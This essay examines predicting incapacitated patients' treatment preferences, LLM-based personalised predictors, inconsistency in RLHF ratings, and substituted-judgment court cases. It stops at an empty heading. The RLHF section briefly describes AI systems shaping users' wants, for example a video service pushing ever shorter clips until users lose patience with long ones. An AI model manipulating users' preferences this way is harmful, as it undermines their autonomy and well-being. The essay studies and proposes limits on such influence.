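The idea of such a program goes back to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007). The paper drew on a review of 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in hypothetical scenarios and surrogates tried to guess their answers. In one scenario, a major stroke had left the patient in a coma for months, and the question was whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate.

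Accuracy varies between studies. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of scenarios involving cognitive impairment, reports a range from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. It includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, so the evidence on whether discussing preferences helps is mixed.

Shalowitz and his colleagues compared surrogates' predictions with a simple rule based on what most Americans want. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. It was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases, which were probably easier than average. Relatives gained no advantage over the rule from knowing the patient. They may be poor judges of the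 person they know, or people's answers may vary in ways that nobody could predict.

In *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, Rid and Wendler (2014) planned a more refined predictor. A representative sample of adults would answer 110 to 130 questions about themselves, their values and their preferences in 10 to 20 scenarios. Each scenario would state the patient's degree of impairment, the burden of treatment, and the likelihood and duration of each outcome. Respondents would also rate how strongly they held each preference. Rid and Wendler wanted considered preferences, so they proposed informing respondents and making them aware of common psychological biases.

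The paper gives three reasons why the predictions would never be completely accurate. Real cases are messier than survey scenarios, clinicians may be unsure which category a case belongs in, and relatives may supply wrong information about the patient. All three are gaps in the program's information, and the list omits the possibility that the patient had not made up her mind.

Rid and Wendler recognise a related problem with recruitment. Hospitals would need the program mainly for patients who left no clear evidence of their wishes, and many people leave none because they would rather not discuss the subject. If they also refuse to take the survey, the program's predictions about them will be based on answers from people who are willing to think about incapacity. Those who avoid the subject may hold different views, but they may also be less likely to have formed any.

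Critics objected that predictions from age, sex and education do not reflect the patient's own values. In response, the 2024 paper *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposed fine-tuning a large language model for each patient, by training it further on material such as her emails, medical records and transcribed conversations with doctors. She might also answer questionnaires or play games that made her trade one value against another. The result would be a "digital psychological twin" that relatives and doctors could question. It would estimate which treatment she preferred, how she wanted others to decide for her, how certain she was and how strong her preferences were.

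By April 2026 the group had started a prototype but not finished it. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no hospital had adopted such a predictor in the 18 years since the original proposal. They blame the predictor's design, which copies an advance directive by giving a few general preferences regardless of the setting or the time available.

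### A prototype that changed some answers

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) tested a small prototype in Singapore. Fifteen people aged 40 and over told a program built on the language model GPT-4o what they valued, including how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. In each, they decided whether they wanted CPR, saw the program's recommendation and reasoning, and said whether they agreed. Their responses went into the program's instructions for the next scenario.

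Participants agreed with the program in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. The National University of Singapore's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, cites this figure as an early result. However, in nine of those 65 cases the participant had first chosen the opposite and agreed after reading the program's reasons. The program matched the participant's first choice in only 56 cases, or 75%. Predicting the more common answer to each scenario would have matched 53, although that answer could be known only after participants had chosen.

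The nine reversals are hard to interpret. The program's recommendations may have matched those people's values better than their first answers did, or they may have persuaded people who had no firm view. Sim and colleagues take the reversals as a sign that influence ran in both directions. In either case, agreement after seeing a recommendation doesn't show how well the program predicts, because the recommendation may have helped produce the agreement.

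*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* describes another test, which used 50 synthetic patients based on the real choices of cancer survivors. Given 28 of each patient's choices between two treatments, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with 70.5% accuracy. Much stronger language models now exist, so neither result shows what a program could achieve today.

### How often people repeat their own answers

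A better model can improve accuracy only as far as people's answers are predictable. In 2014 the psychiatrist and bioethicist Scott Kim objected that people's own answers about treatment are only 60–80% reliable. If patients' answers are no more consistent than that, surrogates who are right 68% of the time may already be close to the limit. The 2024 proposal for a personalised predictor concedes this point. Kim also argued that a sizable minority of people may have no preference to predict.

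Research on the stability of preferences broadly supports his figures. A 2014 review by Auriemma and colleagues found that in 17 of 24 studies, more than 70% of preferences about end-of-life care were stable. For *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer* (2019), Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues interviewed 104 patients whose doctors expected them to live six months or less. At first, 53% put prolonging life ahead of comfort and 47% the reverse. A month later, 81% gave the same answer. During follow-up of up to three months, 68% never changed their answer, and the rest did not shift consistently in either direction.

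These patients were almost evenly divided, so always predicting the more common answer would have been right only 53% of the time at the first interview. A patient's answer from the month before was a much better predictor, which suggests that many had a fairly settled preference. The drop from 81% to 68% does not show that preferences became less settled, because patients had another chance to change their answer at each further interview.

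Less is known about how such preferences form. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (2025), a review of 40 studies, found that research had focused on preferences about particular treatments and neglected what matters most to older people. It calls for studies that follow people as they construct their preferences.

### Why retest agreement does not set the ceiling

Kim's argument about the limit seems to assume that nobody can predict a person's answers better than the person repeats them. A simple model shows why this is wrong. Suppose each person says yes to CPR with some probability *p*, independently each time someone asks. The chance that they give the same answer twice is

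*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Someone who knew *p* would predict the more likely answer and be right with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). Averaging these formulas over a group gives the group's retest agreement and the highest expected accuracy any predictor could achieve.

Two imaginary groups show how much these can differ. In the first, half the people say yes 95% of the time and the other half say yes 50% of the time. In the second, everyone says yes 82% of the time.

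| | Half at 95%, half at 50% | Everyone at 82% |
|---|---|---|
| Retest agreement | about 70% | about 70% |
| Highest possible accuracy | 72.5% | 82% |
| Share with no leaning either way | 50% | none |

The highest possible accuracy is above retest agreement in both groups. A person's earlier answer is sometimes the one they are less likely to give, and anyone who uses it as a forecast repeats it. A predictor who knows which way the person leans avoids that mistake.

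In this model, if retest agreement is *R*, the ceiling on accuracy lies between *R* and

(1 + √(2*R* − 1)) / 2.

The ceiling on accuracy is lowest when some people always give the same answer and the rest toss a coin, and highest when everyone is equally consistent. If retest agreement is 60%, at the bottom of Kim's range, the ceiling is between 60% and 72%, and surrogates at 68% could well be near it. If agreement is 80%, the ceiling is between 80% and 89%, so surrogates could improve by at least 12 points. We therefore can't tell from Kim's figures whether surrogates are close to the ceiling or far below it.

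In a more direct test, Starke and colleagues' program predicted participants' wishes about CPR better than the participants' partners did. So those partners, at least, had not reached the limit of how accurately such wishes can be predicted.

Retest agreement is no better as a measure of how many people are undecided. If *R* is 70%, the share of people who answer at random, as if tossing a coin, could be anything from zero to 60%. Asking a third time would not distinguish the two groups in the table, because about 55% of each would give the same answer all three times. A fourth interview would begin to separate them, because about 19% of the first group would split their answers two and two, compared with 13% of the second. Kim may be right that a sizable minority have no preference, but agreement between two interviews cannot show it.

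The model also assumes that a person's answers are independent of each other, although people remember what they said and sometimes change their minds. Someone who had a 75% chance of saying yes at first might repeat that first answer every time, which would make the ceiling look higher than it was when she first answered. If a patient changes her mind after a bad scan, the ceiling looks too low, because a well-informed predictor could have been right both times.

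### Simulated people scored against themselves

The strongest evidence that proponents cite for personalised prediction comes from a study of survey answers rather than medical decisions. Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, as each of them would. The participants took the survey themselves, then again two weeks later. For each person, the researchers divided the share of answers that the simulation matched by the share that the person repeated. The average was about 85%.

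This score is the simulation's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If people repeated 80 of every 100 answers, a score of 85% would mean the simulation had matched 68 answers, not 85. The best possible predictor can score above 100%. In the group where everyone says yes 82% of the time, it would be right 82% of the time, while people would agree with themselves only 70% of the time, so it would score about 116%.

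Earp and colleagues describe the scoring correctly in their 2026 reply to critics, but then suggest that "something like 85% accuracy" on medical questions would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. That would be true of 85% plain accuracy, but Park's result is not evidence that simulations can reach it. Critics have made a similar mistake. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) writes that the simulations inferred preferences correctly 84% of the time. She also argues that a fine-tuned model would probably do worse, because Park's model had access to the whole interview when it answered.

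### When the records contain nothing

Marchegiani's main objection is that a personalised predictor is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If a patient's emails and messages show what she wanted, her family can read them. If they don't, the program will still produce an answer, based on patterns in the general text used to train the original model. That answer may sound like the patient without reflecting anything she believed.

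Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Suppose that a month earlier Alice had written to a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. A program that predicts she would refuse life support adds nothing to that message. Fine-tuning also loses the message's context, including whether Alice was joking, when she wrote it and to whom. If Alice had never written anything relevant, the program might predict with equal confidence that she wanted life support.

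Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. When asked about life support, it would show Alice's family her statements for and against it, with dates and sources, and leave them to weigh the evidence. The tool might find nothing, and it would expose more of the private lives of Alice and her friends than a prediction would.

Earp and colleagues had already answered several objections of this kind. They treat a model's tendency to fall back on its general training as a technical problem that developers could reduce by fine-tuning it differently. A predictor's output could also include reasons, such as an email in which a man said he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke. Relatives could then judge whether the reason was a good one. Above all, they think predictors should be compared with present practice, in which surrogates often guess wrong and some patients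 have no surrogate.

The reply about reasons brings the predictor closer to Marchegiani's search tool, and the most useful program might both predict and search. But her dilemma overlooks patients who leave hundreds of weak clues, such as treatments they refused, risks they took and remarks about a mother's last illness, with no single message that settles the question. Reading them all might overwhelm a patient's family, and a model could in principle learn how such clues combine. Experiments could show whether it does so better than a relative, but neither side has yet tested a predictor of this kind on medical decisions.

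Both sides tend to assume that when data is missing, the patient had a view and only the evidence of it is missing. But Alice may have written nothing about life support because she never thought about it, or because she thought about it and reached no conclusion. In either case, a better search or more fine-tuning would not help, because there would be no view to find.

Marchegiani's third version of the case raises the same possibility. Alice has long belonged to a church that condemns withdrawing life support from paralysed people, and has often repeated its teaching. Recently she has confided doubts to a friend while telling her family what they want to hear. Marchegiani warns that a predictor would follow her more frequent statements and suppress the more recent and reflective ones. That is a real danger, but giving the recent statements more weight would not necessarily fix it, because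 Alice has begun to rethink her position and may not have finished.

### What to report about someone undecided

If a program estimates a 50% chance that an unconscious woman would want CPR, she may have had a settled view that the program could not identify, or she may have had no settled view. If she had none, her sister's recollections or an old email may show only which way she was leaning when she spoke or wrote.

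A program that reports only "50%" hides this difference. It should also report estimates of how consistently the patient would have answered and how much of its uncertainty comes from missing information. To make these estimates, its developers would need to ask some survey participants the same questions again after several weeks, vary the wording and let people say they are undecided. Rid and Wendler's question about the strength of a preference would help, as would the estimate of certainty in the proposal for a personalised predictor. The National University of Singapore's project has a similar aim. Its developers do not treat preferences as fixed and want their program to point out tensions between a person's values.

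A program can score lower when people are allowed to be undecided. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested predictions of individuals' moral choices with and without an "undecided" answer. A small neural network trained on 20 examples from each person was right 82% of the time when people had to choose, and 76% when they could answer "undecided". Three possible answers are harder to predict than two, but the test that includes "undecided" may still describe people better, because a forced choice turns indecision into a yes or a no, and the program is scored as correct if it predicts that answer. The large language models in the study showed little or no systematic improvement when given the same examples.

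Scoring a program only on accuracy also does nothing to discourage overconfidence, because forecasts of 51% and 99% count as equally correct if the patient says yes. Scoring forecasts by their squared error corrects this. For someone equally likely to say yes or no, a forecast of 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25, while a forecast of 90% has one of 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41. Training a program to minimise this error would therefore penalise confident forecasts about people who were unsure.

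Critics of the personalised predictor point out that language models can also give different answers when a prompt is reworded or made more polite. Earp and colleagues hope that combining the answers to many prompts will reduce this problem. That makes sense when the prompts differ only in ways that would not matter to the patient, but not when they describe CPR in ways that would have changed her own answer.

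For a patient with no settled view, the most informative report might be that she would probably have been undecided, with a forecast of her answer to each wording of the question if those forecasts differ. The staff would still have to act if her heart stopped. If they attempted CPR because that was the hospital's default, they would at least know they were following the default rather than her wishes, and could ask beforehand whether it was sensible for a patient in her condition.

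## Human ratings used to train AI models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of language models ask raters to pick the better of two answers to the same request, or to rate answers one at a time. A reward model learns to predict which answers raters will favour and gives each answer a score. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. A rating expresses a preference about an output, not consent. But the method assumes that each rater has a preference for the comparison to reveal, and a rater may never have thought about the question before.

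Most reward models treat people as roughly rational but prone to error. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual assumption, which is that the chance of choosing an option grows exponentially with its value to the person. In its simplest form, for two answers with rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B), this gives

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

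If raters choose A over B three times in four, the reward model learns a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. It learns the same gap whether every rater has a 75% chance of choosing A or three quarters of them always choose A and the rest always choose B. It would even learn this gap from raters who had no view and always picked the first answer shown, if A came first three times in four.

### Four kinds of response

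*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings are not preferences. It draws on work by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions bore little relation to their answers months earlier. He concluded that many had no opinion to report. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and people may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the results.

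Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar problems in two existing datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains scores from 1,500 people who talked to 21 language models and rated each answer with a slider running from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains ratings from 100 people in the United States, who scored 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100. They rated the harm a helpful answer could do, so their ratings are not preferences between answers.

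The table lists the four kinds of response that Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish, with a test for each. The examples come from 44 cases in PRISM where one person's scores for the same answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points.

| Kind of response | What it is | Test | Example, with one person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | An answer from someone with no preference | Ask again later | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
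| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever comes to mind | Ask in different but equivalent words | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | A product of confusion, carelessness or the order of the options | Change the order, and look for high scores given to obvious failures | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
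| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a firm one | Check that it holds over time and across wordings, and fits related views and behaviour | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 | 1 |

They recommend discarding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking better questions where people construct their preferences, and fixing the rating task where it produces artefacts. None of the consistency tests would catch raters who understand the task differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and each may apply that meaning consistently.

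### Does inconsistency mean there was no preference?

All 44 cases failed the same test, so the researchers had to sort them into four kinds by judgment. They considered, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 cases involving opinions, contested values or tasks. They treat this pattern as evidence for their categories, though the pattern largely follows from how they defined the categories. They also acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical.

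The greeting is a doubtful example of having no preference, because someone who scores it 100 one day and 50 the next may still choose it over an insult every time. She may not know where an adequate greeting belongs on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Likewise, the students whose prices for wine varied with their social security numbers could still say which wine was better.

In some of the 44 cases, both ratings may have been given on the same occasion. After the opening exchange, Kirk and colleagues showed participants two answers from the same model, which could be identical. In one case a participant thanked the model for its advice about investing, and its reply received scores of 100 and 50. Few people would type that message twice, so both scores may come from a single screen. The participant may have moved one slider and paid little attention to the other.

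The wider count of inconsistencies in PRISM has a related weakness. Ghafouri and colleagues found scores at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs of similar exchanges (20%), but the model's answers were identical in only 65 of those 136. In the others, the rater may have had a good reason to score the answers differently.

PluriHarms provides better evidence that wording matters. For three pairs of requests that a single researcher judged equivalent, 71% of raters' paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different technical terms. However, some of the researcher's judgments are debatable. In one pair, both requests are harmless, but one asks which degrees are common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs and the other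 asks where its chief executive went to college.

A more direct test is to repeat a comparison and see whether people choose the same answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people repeated comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. As with retest agreement about medical treatment, this figure alone is not enough to determine how many of the choices were non-attitudes.

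The participants had also said whether their chosen answer was much better or only slightly better, and the "slightly better" choices were much less reliable. So people had some idea of how firm their preferences were, and a reward model could use that information. Ratings can also be consistent when the question is clear. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and no rating changed by more than one point when they saw the pair again in reverse order.

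### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Their appendix suggests smaller effects.

The 13.2-point difference is between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. To study the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure of 18.7% seems to come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 out of 150.

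Even 17 changed verdicts would matter to a developer, but Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, whose verdicts change easily. Removing half the raters at random might also have changed some verdicts, and the appendix does not include that comparison.

"Inconsistent" has a different meaning in this analysis. The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, then divided that by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 for privacy means the person's scores for privacy requests vary about as much as their scores in general.

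But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who gives 10 to a question about how a school records grades and 80 to one about its pupils' personal details may be making a sensible distinction. A stricter rater who gives both 90 varies less within the theme and may appear more consistent. This could help explain why the more consistent raters gave higher harm scores (a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average score), even if every rater had a view. Most raters also had ratios below 1, so their scores were more consistent than chance would produce.

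### Weak preferences and missing ones

Defenders of the standard method can reply that it already allows for inconsistency. In a random utility model, the value a person places on each option varies somewhat between occasions. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and the reward model learns a modest gap between them. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, but they argue that such a model cannot distinguish a weak preference from a non-attitude or from a choice that depends on features the AI should not learn from, such as wording or order.

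These two problems differ in how much damage they do. Suppose 100 raters each have a 75% chance of choosing A over B, and another 100 have no preference and toss a coin. Including the second group lowers A's share from 75% to 62.5%, and the gap the reward model learns between A and B from 1.1 to about 0.5. A still wins, and more ratings would make its lead clearer.

Raters who always pick the first answer are more dangerous, because they can make B win if B usually comes first. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that such response biases do not disappear as a dataset grows. Developers can randomise the order of the answers, which makes these raters' choices effectively random. Wording is harder to deal with, because no version of a request is neutral.

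Repeating some items can show which problem a dataset has, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of them would add $250 to a $5,000 rating job. They also recommend letting raters say they are unsure. It is unknown whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent ratings would produce a better reward model.

### Treating ratings as evidence of values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers should stop trying to match AI systems to people's preferences. On their account, people construct preferences from values and reasons, judging an option by several standards and weighing those standards against each other where they can before deciding. A rating is therefore evidence about the standards. They argue that, in practice, raters already judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than report what they personally want. They think developers should aim for an AI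 system that meets the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards.

This would change what developers ask raters. The person who rated the answer about Kanye West 87 and later 54 may have valued its balance the first time and disliked its evasiveness the second. Separate questions about balance and candour might get steady answers even though the overall score changed. It would also change what an assistant does when a user's values conflict and the user has no way to weigh them. On this view, a good assistant would help the user make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is better.

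But people may construct their answers about standards too. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that people would support "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" to different degrees, although the researchers consider the two statements equivalent. If the rater has never weighed balance against candour, knowing that she values both does not determine how the AI should answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open what an assistant should do when a person's values change for reasons other than learning or reflection, because nobody has a clear way to say which of these changes are legitimate.

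### Limiting how AI systems shape preferences

Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from that last problem in *Constructive Alignment*. They regard asking for a preference as an intervention that helps to form it, and expect AI systems to influence what people want, whatever the designers intend. For example, a video service that optimises for immediate enjoyment may recommend ever shorter clips until its users lose patience with long ones. It would then be satisfying preferences it had helped to create.

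Their proposal treats a person's preferences as changing over time, partly in response to what the system does and how it presents information. The system would still try to improve the person's well-being, but within five limits. It should not set people's short-term wants against their deeper values. People should be able to endorse the results later. The system should not change preferences too much or too fast, and it should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

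The limit on influence is one example of how this might work. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance between a person's expected preferences at time *t* with the system and their expected preferences at that time under some baseline. Δ(*t*) may not exceed a maximum at any time, and the sum of Δ(*t*) over time may not exceed a total budget *B*. Developers would therefore have to follow users over time, whereas RLHF requires only a rating of each answer. They would also have to count the design of the rating screen as part of the system's influence.

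Kanwal and Tran do not say how large the budget should be, and the right baseline depends on the case. They suggest that the baseline for a teaching program might be the influence of a human tutor. A baseline of no intervention would be a poor choice for someone with an addiction, whose preferences may need to change. The framework also needs a separate judgement about which changes are improvements. A person's later endorsement cannot fully settle that, because a system that has changed what they value may also have changed what they endorse.

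Preferences are also hard to measure. Nobody can observe them directly, so developers would have to infer them from behaviour, conversation or answers to questions. If asking helps to form a preference, frequent checks on how far the system has changed someone's preferences could change them further and use up part of the budget.

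## What a patient who never said would have decided

Developers who doubt a rating can ask the rater again, but in 1976 a Massachusetts court had to decide about chemotherapy for a man whom nobody had ever been able to ask. Joseph Saikewicz was 67 and had lived in state institutions since 1923. He had a mental age of under three, communicated with gestures and grunts, and could not tell doctors whether he was in pain. In April 1976 they found he had acute leukaemia, which they regarded as invariably fatal. His two sisters, the only relatives anyone could find, preferred not to become involved.

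*Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (Liacos, 1977) sets out the medical evidence. Chemotherapy produced a temporary remission in 30 to 50% of patients, usually lasting two to thirteen months, and the trial judge put Saikewicz's chance at 30 to 40%. The drugs would make him much sicker at first. The treatment also required his cooperation for several weeks, which he could not give, so staff might have to restrain him. Without treatment he would probably die within weeks or months, and without much pain. In May the judge ordered that Saikewicz not be given chemotherapy. The state's highest court upheld the order in July, and he died of pneumonia in September.

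### The court's test

The trial judge had also found that most leukaemia patients who can choose accept chemotherapy. A program trained on their choices would have predicted that Saikewicz would accept it too. Justice Liacos, writing for the court, accepted such figures as evidence but said they were not decisive, because the aim was to find out what this particular man wanted and needed. He wrote that the right decision was the one Saikewicz would have made if he were competent but took into account "the present and future incompetency of the individual".

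This describes a strange decision maker, who understands leukaemia, percentages and death but is deciding for a man who understands none of them. The court had a good reason for the second half of its test, though. Other patients know why the drugs make them ill, and hope helps them to bear it, whereas Saikewicz would have experienced only pain and confusion. Liacos suggests a fair comparison that nobody had put to people in a survey. It would ask them to imagine knowing only that something unfamiliar was about to happen to them, that it would hurt, that strangers might tie them down, and that the benefits were beyond their comprehension.

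But these considerations show what chemotherapy would have been like for Saikewicz, not what he preferred. The judge gave six reasons against treatment, and Liacos says that any patient would weigh four of them: age, side effects, poor odds and immediate suffering. The reason specific to Saikewicz, his inability to cooperate, also concerns his welfare. Nothing in the evidence shows how a competent Saikewicz would have weighed a few more months of life against weeks of fear. A court that asked only what was best for him could have reached the same decision from the same facts.

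Liacos contrasts Saikewicz with Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state whose father had asked a New Jersey court for permission to disconnect her respirator. Her father could draw on years of affection and conversation. Liacos concedes that deciding for Saikewicz might require relying more on objective criteria, but insists that the attempt to follow the man's own values "must not, and need not, be abandoned".

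Courts had applied the rule without evidence of a person's own wishes before. Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, draws on a legal history by Louise Harmon to trace the rule to nineteenth-century property cases. Relatives of a rich man who had become insane would ask for a share of his surplus income. Judges could not give his money away on their own authority, so they asked whether he would have given it if he were of sound mind, which his earlier life might show. Later courts asked the same question about people who had never been competent, for whom there could be no evidence beyond what a reasonable person would do.

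### Asking a child's future self

Children have not yet been competent, but most will be. Wilkinson and colleagues consider a program that would predict the preferences a child will have as an adult. Their main example is a twelve-year-old with a failing heart who refuses a transplant. They base her on Hannah Jones, a British girl who later changed her mind, had the operation and said at eighteen that she was glad she had.

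Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish two questions that such a program might answer: what the adult Hannah would decide if she could travel back and choose for the child, and whether she will be glad of the decision actually made. Only the second answer can be checked later, and even then the decision may influence the result. A child may grow up to approve of her parents' decision whether they accept or refuse a treatment. With some other choices, she will regret whichever option she gets. If Hannah had died at thirteen, there would have been no adult Hannah to judge the decision. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a future self has no authority to decide for a present child, and that predicted preferences matter mainly as evidence of the child's best interests.

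They think prediction is probably inappropriate for people who, like Saikewicz, will never be able to decide. No competent adult has ever belonged to this group, so the program would have to learn from people without the impairment, whose values developed differently. They would decide by the patient's best interests instead, which is arguably what the court ended up doing for Saikewicz. They do allow a more modest prediction of what such a person, with his impairment, will want. The staff who had looked after Saikewicz for decades could have predicted how he would react to needles and strange rooms, and his reactions could have shown whether they were right.

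### What "if competent" leaves out

Most patients who cannot decide were once able to, so a surrogate can imagine them as they were then. Linus Broström, Mats Johansson and Morten Klemme Nielsen argue in *What the patient would have decided* (2007) that the question of what a patient would decide "if she were competent" is still incomplete, because it does not specify how competent she is, what she believes, what mood she is in or what is going on around her. They call this the problem of underdetermined decision conditions.

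Nora, an invented patient, is 72. A stroke has left her unconscious, and her doctors are deciding whether to make an opening in her windpipe so that a ventilator can support her for longer. If she wakes, she will need help washing and dressing for the rest of her life. Had they asked her in the month before the stroke, she would have said yes, because she was newly widowed, sleeping badly and agreeing to whatever a doctor suggested. At fifty she would have said no, because she made up her mind quickly then and said she would rather die than have someone wash her.

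For most of her adult life, however, Nora left medical decisions to her sister, so if she had acted in character, she would have decided nothing. If instead she had been rested and well informed, with time to think about how her husband had lived after his own stroke, she would have accepted the ventilator for a month and wanted the doctors to stop if she had not woken by then.

*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* (Stout 2022) describes how Broström and his colleagues assess these possibilities. The last competent moment is a poor choice for someone whose mind failed slowly. The years when she was at her best may be long past. Her characteristic state may be a bad one for making decisions, as with a man who was mildly depressed for most of his life. For him, they write, "Indecisiveness, rather than a definite choice, would be the result." Ideal conditions avoid these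 defects, but the person who decides under them has never existed, and it is not obvious why following that person's decision would respect the actual patient's autonomy.

For many patients the choice of conditions makes no difference. A lifelong Jehovah's Witness would probably have refused a blood transfusion at thirty and at seventy, tired or rested. The argument shows only that the rule can fail to give an answer. It fails for Nora because her answer, like the tenant's to the photographer, depends on conditions that nobody has specified.

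The developers of a preference predictor also make this choice when they decide whom to survey and how. Broström and Johansson make a related criticism of the studies that measure how well relatives guess. Those studies record preferences about hypothetical situations, but the rule concerns the preference the patient would have had under suitable conditions. Relatives who disagree with a patient's hurried answer may therefore be right about what she would have decided after proper thought. But nobody can observe that more considered answer, so it would be as hard to show that the relatives were right as to show that they were wrong.

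### The patient who would not need the treatment

In 1983 the philosopher Edward Wierenga raised a different difficulty. *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals* (Nagasawa 2008) explains it with one of his cases. Brother Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic religious order, suffered massive brain damage during a hernia operation in 1979 and was left on a respirator. He had once discussed the Quinlan case and agreed that doctors may withdraw a respirator only from a patient who is deeply unconscious and beyond hope. A judge concluded that Fox, if competent, would ask doctors to turn off his respirator. But a competent Fox would be conscious, so by his own principle doctors may not withdraw it.

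The Quinlan court tried to avoid this by imagining that Karen Quinlan became miraculously lucid for a short while, knowing that she would soon relapse. That does not work for Fox either, because a man who had just woken by a miracle might well ask his doctors to wait for another one.

Deborah Barnbaum's solution, which Nagasawa adopts in a revised form, separates the patient who decides from the patient the decision is about. Philosophers often analyse statements about what would have happened using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Barnbaum asks whether Fox, in the nearest world where he can consent (the one that differs least from ours), consents to doctors turning off the respirator in *this* world. He is awake there and unconscious here, so there is no contradiction. Nagasawa suggests another version for anyone who finds consent across worlds odd. The competent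 Fox need only believe that turning off the respirator would be best for him if he were in the actual Fox's condition.

People do something similar whenever they tell an anaesthetist, while still awake, what to do if an operation goes wrong while they are unconscious. So Wierenga's puzzle shows that the rule is usually worded carelessly, not that it is incoherent. Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, accept that these repairs may deal with the puzzle, but object that they neglect the moral reasons for asking the question at all. The repairs also do not solve Nora's problem, because somebody still has to say whether the Nora who considers her unconscious self is fifty or seventy-two.

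Nagasawa thinks even the repaired rule fails for people who were never competent. His example is John Storar, a 52-year-old man with bladder cancer and a mental age of about eighteen months, whose mother asked a court to stop his blood transfusions. A trial judge found clear and convincing evidence that Storar would have wanted them stopped. New York's Court of Appeals called it unrealistic to ask what he would have wanted, and compared the question to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" Nagasawa himself objects that nobody can identify the nearest world in which Storar can decide. We do not know which facts would have to be different, or what sort of man he would be if they were.

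Much of that is a problem of knowledge, and Nagasawa leaves open whether the difficulty is merely practical. He also mentions that two possible worlds might be equally near ours, with Storar agreeing in one and refusing in the other, which would be more than a practical difficulty.

### When two answers are equally near

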